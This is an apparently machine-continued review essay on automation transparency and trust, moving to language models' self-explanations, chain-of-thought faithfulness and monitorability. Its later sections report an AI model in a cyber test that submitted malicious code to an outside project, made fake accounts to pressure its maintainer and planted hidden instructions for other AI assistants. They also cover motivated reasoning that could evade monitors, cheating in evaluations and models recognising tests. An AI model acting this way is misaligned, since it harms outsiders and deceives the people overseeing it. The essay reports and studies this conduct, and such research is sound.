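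The formula doesn't include the benefit in the opening example, where labels showed a busy navigator which recommendations to examine. This benefit depends on time being short. The students had only one task, and 25 seconds may have been enough to check most recommendations. The researchers point out that graded alarms helped people who had a second task, and suggest repeating their experiment with one. The results so far are evidence against combining reasons with confidence for unhurried users, but they provide little evidence about busy ones.

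### When the aid's reliability changes

Users may also examine an aid's reasons more closely if they know it is often wrong. In an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), participants used an aid to choose between unmanned vehicles. The aid was right 65% or 90% of the time, and participants learned its reliability before each block of missions. The displays gave medium or high transparency.

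When the aid's reliability was low, the more transparent display led people to reject more wrong advice and less correct advice. When reliability was high, people accepted too many of the aid's rare errors, whichever display they had. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people didn't look closely at the information because they expected the aid to be right.

So mechanism information may help people catch errors when they have a reason to look for them. But everyone in the experiment was told the aid's true reliability, so people could have become suspicious because they had read "65%" or because they kept seeing the aid fail. Researchers would have to hide the figure from half of the participants to separate these explanations.

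Other experiments that varied both reliability and transparency had mixed results on whether the two interact. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes two that found no interaction. In another, by Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), people ran an automated coffee-making system, and transparency made their trust depend more on the system's reliability. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency made trust depend less on reliability.

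In Short's own experiments, the effect of added information depended heavily on what it revealed. Students in each experiment used forecasts to decide whether a school should close, and the rule was to close if at least six inches of snow fell. The forecasting service led to the right decision 70% or 90% of the time. Sometimes students also saw the temperature, humidity, air pressure and wind data that the forecast was based on.

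In the first experiment, with 208 students, this weather data agreed with the forecast even when the forecast was wrong. Students who saw the data made less accurate decisions. In the second, with 163 students, the data could conflict with a wrong forecast and so reveal the error. Students then followed the forecasts less often, but their decisions were no more accurate than without the data. Several said the weather symbols confused them, which may be why they couldn't tell which forecasts to reject.

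Feedback on outcomes affected students' trust differently from the display of weather data. In the first experiment, students gave higher trust ratings before each outcome when the forecast came with weather data. But after ten forecasts and their outcomes, their overall trust in the two services didn't differ. The service's true reliability didn't affect the ratings students gave before each outcome, but it clearly affected their overall trust. It seems that the weather data influenced students' first impressions and the outcomes influenced their final judgement. In the second experiment, though, students still trusted the service with weather data more at the end.

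### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Short gives the average effects of transparency from the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, measured in standard deviations:

| Effect of transparency on | Overall | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Errors fell less than half as much when the automation failed as they did in routine operation. This difference may be why Pharmer and colleagues describe the size of the effect inconsistently. It also fits the vehicle experiments, in which fuller displays helped people accept right advice more than they helped people reject wrong advice. Worryingly, dependence rose most when the automation failed.

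Rajabiyazdi's (2023) dissertation, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, which included an experiment and a meta-analysis, reached a much less favourable conclusion. In the experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. They saw the weights behind a machine-learning model's output, its decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that giving the model's reasons improved students' performance, reliance or trust, or reduced their workload.

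Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Only ten were similar enough for the comparison it reports, and Rajabiyazdi says these do not show that transparency improves performance on average.

The two analyses probably measured different things. Rajabiyazdi's ten studies each measured the effect of adding one type of information, sometimes to a display that already contained several others. Sargent and colleagues counted 81 studies in which researchers introduced or increased transparency. If some of these added several types of information at once, their effects would be larger. If the types also overlap, the last one added will have a smaller effect than the first. Rajabiyazdi notes that Sargent and colleagues did not specify the basis for their comparisons, so it is hard to check how much this difference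 matters.

The number of studies matters too. Suppose the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. The margin of error for the average is then

1.96 × √[(0.5² + 0.3²) / n]

With ten studies, the uncertainty in the average benefit is 0.36, so an analysis could easily miss a benefit of 0.3. With 81 studies, the uncertainty falls to 0.13, and the same benefit would be clear. Failing to find a benefit in ten studies therefore doesn't rule out a real one. These figures are invented, but 81 studies do give a more precise estimate than ten.

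Both could also overestimate the benefit if researchers are more likely to publish successful displays. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this.

An average is of limited use to a designer, who needs to know what will happen with one new system. If the average benefit were 0.5 and effects varied as in the example, the benefit for a new system could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.5. Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is little evidence for transparency as a principle that works across systems. It could still have reliable benefits in one kind of task. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled their laboratory's experiments on choosing between unmanned vehicles and found that more transparent displays made people more accurate, faster and more trusting, and reduced their workload.

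### Workload, expertise and attention

In the vehicle task, the fuller display could save students work because it showed calculations they would otherwise have had to do themselves. A display that gives people something new to watch may add work.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested such a display in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, with 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once: keeping a moving circle on a target, watching for warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel. When a computer model estimated that they were overloaded, an automated system either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. In the transparent version, an extra panel showed their estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would step in.

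The panel raised the aviators' workload on a combined measure that included their ratings, heart and eye activity, and task performance. It had no significant effect on trust. Letting the aviators decide whether to hand over a task improved their situation awareness. It also made them monitor automated tasks less, which Vogl and colleagues took as a sign of trust.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel also reduced situation awareness, including the ability to predict what would happen next. Their paper is inconsistent on this, because in describing one analysis they say that transparency supported such predictions. The panel also let aviators change some of the system's settings, so some of the extra work may have come from these controls.

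This panel gave mechanism information about when the system would take over, but no reasons for a recommendation that the aviator had to judge. The study is therefore weak evidence against explaining advice, and better evidence that a live display can do more harm than good when someone is already doing four tasks.

Experience doesn't remove this problem. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) tested transparent displays on 34 ship navigators. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists their study among several of experts that generally favour transparency, but also cites it as a reason for care when decisions are urgent. A navigator can't use a display that takes longer to read than the time she has before she must turn.

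*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports experiments in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their work suggests that making a single automated component transparent, such as the controller of one pump, is fairly simple. Doing the same for automation that runs much of the plant may change who does what in the control room, with unexpected effects on performance. Rajabiyazdi cites them for a case in which operators of more capable automation performed worse when the automation disclosed more information, although the operators' trust was better calibrated.

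People also differ in how well they can use the same display. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between unmanned vehicles with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency made people more accurate if they were good at controlling their attention, but not if they were less good at it. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when some users don't benefit.

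In their second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about both the current route and the one that RoboLeader proposed. The agent's reasons no longer had much effect overall. Participants could now compare the routes themselves, so they had less need for the agent's reasons. But people who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others when they saw reasons, whether or not they also saw the age of the report.

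Vogl and colleagues suggest showing such information on demand, so that busy users can ignore it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two studies of the vehicle task, where participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a wrong decision would be more serious. Being able to choose didn't make them more accurate than always having either display. This may be because the fuller display didn't improve accuracy in these studies even when it was always shown.

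People who choose for themselves when to open the fuller display may also open it on the wrong missions, because how hard a mission seems to them doesn't necessarily indicate whether the aid is wrong. The aid can easily miss a condition on a mission that looks simple. A confidence label could show users when the fuller display is worth opening. Using the label this way would test whether error and mechanism information work together more directly than showing both on every mission.

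### Accuracy or explanation?

A designer sometimes has to choose between a simple system that people can understand and a more accurate one that they can't. When Short asked participants which forecasts they preferred, most chose the ones with weather data. Most also thought these were more accurate, although both kinds were equally reliable.

These answers suggest that people may choose badly if they judge accuracy by how much a system shows them. In Short's first experiment, decisions were more accurate with more reliable forecasts and less accurate with the weather data, so anyone choosing between a 70% service with the data and a 90% service without it should have taken the second. The answers don't show that people value explanation above accuracy, because nobody had to give up one for the other, and many students thought they were getting both.

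Whether a system with or without explanations is the better choice depends on how well users can act on the explanations. In the earlier calculation for a system that was right 75% of the time, the user was correct in 82.5% of cases with a helpful explanation and in 67.5% with a poorer one. If she accepted everything from an unexplained system, it would have to be right more than 82.5% of the time to serve her better than the system with the helpful explanation. An unexplained system that was right only 70% of the time would still serve her better than the one with the poorer explanation.

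## Can users rely on what language models and AI agents say about themselves?

Some experimenters could study how people respond to information about a system because they knew whether that information was accurate. Pharmer and colleagues knew Caskade's formula, so they could tell their students truthfully which factors it considered. Gegoff and colleagues knew that the bars on their display were the scores the system had actually used, mistakes included. Kokje and colleagues deliberately gave some people a false accuracy figure, but they knew the true one.

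Researchers can't assume that a language model accurately explains how it produced its output. If a user asks a chatbot why it advised her to refuse a loan, the model generates the explanation the same way it generated the advice. Nobody has checked that explanation against the computation behind the advice, which can't be reduced to a one-line formula. The explanation may be right, but the user can't tell from its fluency, because a wrong one could be just as fluent.

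### Understood but false

A user can fully understand a disclosure that is false. Suppose an aid on a ship's bridge displays "turn right to comply with the collision regulations", but it recommends right turns because most of the ships in its training data turned right. A navigator who can repeat the message would get full marks for situation awareness if researchers marked her answers against the display. But she would wrongly expect the aid to recommend a left turn whenever the regulations called for one.

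| | She understands it | She doesn't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure is true | She can predict the aid and correct its assumptions. | She learns nothing, and has to trust the advice or reject it. |
| The disclosure is false | She predicts the aid wrongly, and may trust it for a reason that doesn't hold. | The content can't mislead her, but she may find it reassuring that there is an explanation. |

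A false explanation can lead even a careful reader to trust a system too much. Take a system that is right 75% of the time and whose explanations show how it really reached its answers. As in the earlier example, the user finds a flaw in the explanations of 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. When she finds no flaw, the chance that the answer is right is

(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 87%

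Now suppose a language model replaces the old system. It is also right 75% of the time, but it writes a plausible justification for whatever answer it gives. She reads the justifications just as carefully and never finds a flaw, so the chance that an answer is right stays at 75%. If she relies on her experience with the old system, she will estimate that chance at 87% every time.

A disclosure can also mislead without containing anything false. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can change a person's decision by choosing which facts to disclose. It also notes that a model can sound confident and warm whether or not it is competent.

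Users may settle for a false explanation because a genuine one can take too long to find. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer looks through its own concepts for one that the listener also knows, and builds a chain from there to whatever needs explaining. Both sides are honest and want to succeed, but they don't know in advance which concepts they share. If the explainer has N_R concepts, shares N_K of them with the listener, and can move from any concept to any other, the expected number of attempts is

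N_R / (N_K + 1)

With 100 concepts, this is 20 attempts if they share four, and five if they share nineteen.

Each failed attempt also suggests that they share fewer concepts than the listener hoped. Suppose there are ten concepts left to try, and she thinks it equally likely that she knows four of them or none. The first attempt then has a 20% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 12.5%. If an attempt takes effort equal to 15% of the explanation's value to her, she should give up after two failures, even though she may know four of the remaining eight.

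She then has to accept or reject the advice without understanding it. Truong and colleagues worry that language models will offer compelling but spurious explanations in such cases, and that people who come to trust a model this way will ask for fewer explanations later. Spurious explanations are probably also quicker to find, since they have to connect with something the user knows but needn't lead back to the real reason. The theoretical model shows that honest explanation can fail under its assumptions, but not how often it does.

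### Stated goals and actual conduct

Developers publish documents about how their language models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Of the senses of intention distinguished earlier, these documents mostly describe the designer's purpose and whose interests the model should serve. They can accurately describe what the developer wants even when the model behaves differently, because a developer can only train a language model towards a specification and then test how well the training worked. The Caskade aid, by contrast, always applied the penalty for breaking the regulations because its programmers wrote it into the formula.

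A test in July 2026 showed how far conduct can depart from such a document. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, which required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

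In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be honest, and creating fake accounts to pressure someone is deceptive.

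A display of the agent's current goal would not have warned anyone, because "retrieve the flag" would have been accurate throughout. The danger was in how the model pursued that goal, which an operator would have seen only in a plan detailed enough to include the attack. This limits how much the robot experiments can reassure users, because people in those experiments needed to know little more than which cup the arm was reaching for.

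*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. An agent on a long task regularly summarises its work so far, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

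The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, Mythos 5 continued the task while a simulator generated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model might have given this order less weight because it was in a summary and not in the operator's instructions, where such an order would normally appear.

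Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The models answered the question about harm correctly, and nobody had asked them what they were about to do, so they did not misstate their intentions. An operator would be wrong to assume that a model that can recognise an attack as harmful will not carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have enough information about the training to test this.

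Mythos 5's reasons for its conduct were less reliable than its judgement of harm. It often justified its conduct by saying that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it argued that the maintainer was probably an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that favours completing tasks.

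This kind of reasoning can mislead anyone who relies on it to supervise an agent. After a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its automated monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for four other models. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Their lower attack rate may therefore mean that they behave better, or only that they are more able to recognise tests.

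### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning appears to explain in detail how the model reaches its answer. To test whether it is accurate, researchers change one part of the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions that part.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient with chest pain 100 times, and then another 100 times with only the patient's sex changed. It diagnoses a heart attack 70 times for the man and 40 times for the woman. The patient's sex must therefore make a difference to at least 30 answers in every 100. If the model gives the patient's sex as a factor in its reasoning for only two of them, it leaves out a real influence on at least 28. A doctor who read the reasoning for those 28 wouldn't know that the patient's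 sex had affected the diagnosis. That is a fault even if the model is right to take sex into account, as it may be, since some diseases are more common in men.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, calls this an intervention test. With it, researchers can only find the influences they think of changing. A model that says the patient's sex affected its answer might still fail to mention that the hospital's name did too. Mentioning a factor also doesn't prove that it affected the answer.

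In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

One explanation for such results is that the models didn't need to write anything down. If a model can answer a question at once, its written reasoning may just justify an answer it has already computed. On harder problems, the model has to work through the steps in writing, so it might seem that everything important must appear there.

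*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes tests of this idea on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. In a medical diagnosis task that the models could not do well without written reasoning, the patient's sex strongly influenced their answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. A model may need to write down some of its steps and still leave out an influence on all of them. These models were fairly small, though, and the result may differ for the largest ones.

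In the cyber tests, among the runs in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% included reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. For the other attacks, we can't tell from the written reasoning whether the possibility of harm played no part or the model just didn't mention it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own work, where they relied heavily on the models' reasoning and answers and had no sure way to verify them.

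Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two warning signs. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, since nobody can read reasoning that isn't written down. The other is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains when told to, since a model with this ability could also leave out information.

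They found that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and that some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good results, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect signs of how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

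Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model specifically to write informative reasoning made its behaviour easier to predict, and links the gains to reasoning that more faithfully reflected what drove the answers. It is unclear whether the gains would last through further training.

The same paper separates three ways monitoring can fail. The information may be missing from the reasoning, it may be there in a form people can't follow, or it may be clear and readers may still draw the wrong conclusion. Better displays can help with the last two problems but not with the first, as when the patient's sex never appears in the text.

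### What people make of reasoning and plans

Few users can run intervention tests. They see one answer with one piece of reasoning, and have to decide whether to believe it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged a model's answers that they could not check. Different groups saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation written afterwards. The reasoning and the later explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, but no better at telling them apart.

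We should expect roughly this when people have no other evidence to compare an explanation with. The experiment therefore applies poorly to a programmer who can run the code a model has written, and better to someone who asks a legal or medical question outside her knowledge.

People can miss flaws in the text of a model's reasoning, even though these should be easier to catch because finding them takes only logic. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in chains of reasoning and asked people to judge the reasoning. People who agreed with the model more and trusted it more were less likely to notice the errors. Their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. These are correlations, so trust may have made people careless, or missing the errors may have led them to trust the model.

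Readers often overlooked errors where a step was missing. The paper suggests that they filled the gap themselves, as people do in conversation when a speaker leaves out something obvious. This is worrying because the intervention tests find the same kind of omission. For example, a doctor who reads a sound argument for a diagnosis has no reason to suspect that the patient's sex changed the diagnosis.

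Researchers have also tried to make reasoning easier to follow. *ReTrace* (2025) tested interactive diagrams of a model's reasoning. Participants answered nine questions about each piece of reasoning. They had to summarise the model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident, estimate how much of the reasoning was checking, and point out any unnecessary steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares formats for presenting reasoning by whether people can see how the steps depend on each other, locate an error, and match their trust to the evidence shown.

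Someone could do well on nearly all of these measures and still be wrong about how the model works. The measures test whether people understand the text, and the "step at which the model became confident" is a step in that text. If the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote anything, a participant who picked the expected step would be marked correct but learn something false. To measure understanding of the model, researchers could ask people to predict how its answer would change if the patient were a woman, then run the model to check their predictions.

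Users can check an agent's plan more easily than its reasoning, because they can watch what the agent does next. They can also change the plan before it causes trouble. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people worked with a language-model agent that wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out. The experiment varied how much users took part in each stage.

All the high-risk tasks began with an imperfect plan, but many users considered these plans trustworthy, regardless of how involved they had been. Their trust was much better calibrated on low-risk tasks, where the initial plans were good. This contrast doesn't show that users judged low-risk plans more carefully, because someone who trusted every plan without reading it would produce the same result.

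Involving users in planning generally made the plans worse, especially the three that were already perfect. It helped in one task, where the original plan contained a grammar error. Users who changed a correct plan risked introducing errors, a problem similar to that of the students who rejected Caskade's correct advice. Reviewing plans may be more useful for preventing actions the user would never allow than for improving the agent's work, but the experiment didn't test this.

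### Why a benchmark's error rate may not apply

A developer can measure how often a model is wrong on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. This error rate is more trustworthy than the model's stated confidence because it doesn't depend on the model's statements about itself. But it describes the model's performance on those questions, and an agent's work can differ from them.

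The most obvious is length. Suppose an agent gets 99% of individual steps right, and a task takes 100 steps. If any mistake ruins the task and the mistakes are independent, the agent will complete

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

of its tasks. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and it will complete 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%. A user who knows only the error rate for single steps can't tell which of these to expect, because the result depends mostly on how well the agent recovers.

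On a long task, the agent also chooses its own steps, so it meets situations that nobody put in the test. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, add that the agent itself may change between tasks. Its developer may update the model or its instructions, give it new tools, or let it remember earlier conversations. An error rate measured in March may therefore no longer apply in June, even though the agent's name and appearance are the same.

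It is also not always clear what counts as an error. A ship's turn is either right or wrong, but a report, a holiday plan or a piece of software can be useful in some respects and poor in others, and reasonable people may disagree about it. Lou and colleagues argue that users then have to judge whether the work is fit for its purpose, which no single percentage can measure.

A success rate can also hide how the agent succeeded. If Mythos 5 had retrieved the flag by attacking an outsider, a benchmark that checked only for the flag would have recorded a success. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of the institute's evaluations of cyber capability. It also reports that models solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. The measured error rate therefore depends on a computing limit that users may never see and that may differ from the limit in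 the product they use.

The rate of unsanctioned actions also depends on the circumstances. In the original runs it was 9 in 43, or 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. In the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code 60% of the time, but those scenarios started with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which may have made an attack more likely. The two figures also measure different things, since the 21% covers any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders. Neither is a general rate of misbehavior for the model, and an office worker who uses a related model to sort invoices can't infer her own risk from either.

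An organisation could get a more useful figure by sampling its agent's finished tasks and checking both the results and the steps that led to them. This is like the hospital working out how often an aid's boxes are right among its own patients. Checking an agent takes more work, because someone may need hours to review a task that took the agent minutes, and the organisation would have to start again whenever the model changed.

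### Situation awareness when the goals shift

Endsley developed her theory for pilots, whose aircraft don't change their aims in flight, but an AI agent may change its aims while it works. For example, a user might ask an assistant to organise her week around work, family and exercise. On Monday it keeps her evenings free of work. By Wednesday it has inferred from her emails that a deadline matters more, and it starts to fill the evenings with work. Each change to the calendar looks sensible, so she might approve them one by one without noticing that the assistant's priorities have changed.

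Lou and colleagues argue that this undermines the assumption in theories of teamwork that team members' understanding should converge over time as they form a shared picture of the task, compare it with events, and correct it. That works if what they are trying to understand stays fairly stable. If the agent's plans and priorities keep changing, repeated updating could make the user's and the agent's understanding diverge further. For example, a user might correct the assistant's calendar, but the assistant draws the wrong lesson from the correction, so its next plan is further from what she wanted.

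They also warn that a person and an agent can understand a situation in the same way while the person loses control of it. For example, a user and her assistant may agree on every appointment in the calendar but not on what the assistant may do next without asking. Mirsky and colleagues make the related point that a user may let an agent gather information while expecting to make the important decisions herself, and that systems often don't state this boundary. Asking for approval at every step wouldn't solve the problem, because people tire of the requests or lack the context to judge them.

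On these theorists' view, an agent that states its goal at the start would also have to report when its priorities change, what trade-offs it now makes, and which of its actions have ruled out other options. The extended SAT model of Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues already allowed for replanning, but it assumed that the agent reported its real goals and that those goals changed for reasons the operator could see.

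The reply is that Endsley's three levels survive all this, because they describe what a person needs to know and not what kind of machine she is working with. Lou and colleagues make this argument too, and change only what each level refers to:

| Level | With a fixed decision aid | With an agent whose goals can shift |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Notice the recommendation | Notice that the agent has changed course |
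| Comprehension | Understand what the recommendation means | Understand how the agent has divided up the task, and whether that still serves the user's aims |
| Projection | Predict the next step | Predict which goals the agent will put first if they conflict |

For the third level, they propose measuring "projection congruence", or how far the person and the agent expect the same future and give competing goals the same weight. The user would fail this measure if she expected the assistant to protect family dinners but it expected to move them.

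The levels are still useful for listing what the user of an agent should know and for finding where she went wrong. But they are harder to measure than before. Researchers can score a navigator's answers against the ship simulator's record, but no such record exists for an agent's priorities. If they score the user's answers against what the agent reports, they are again measuring whether she has read the display. Lou and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for representations of its task and of the user's aims, though they recognise that these are hard to translate into concepts people use.

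Projection is easier to score because researchers can ask the user what the agent will do next and then let it continue. They could also create a conflict between two goals, ask her which one the agent will sacrifice, and check whether she was right. A user who had just heard Mythos 5 call the attack harmful would probably have predicted that it would stop, and its next few steps would have shown she was wrong.
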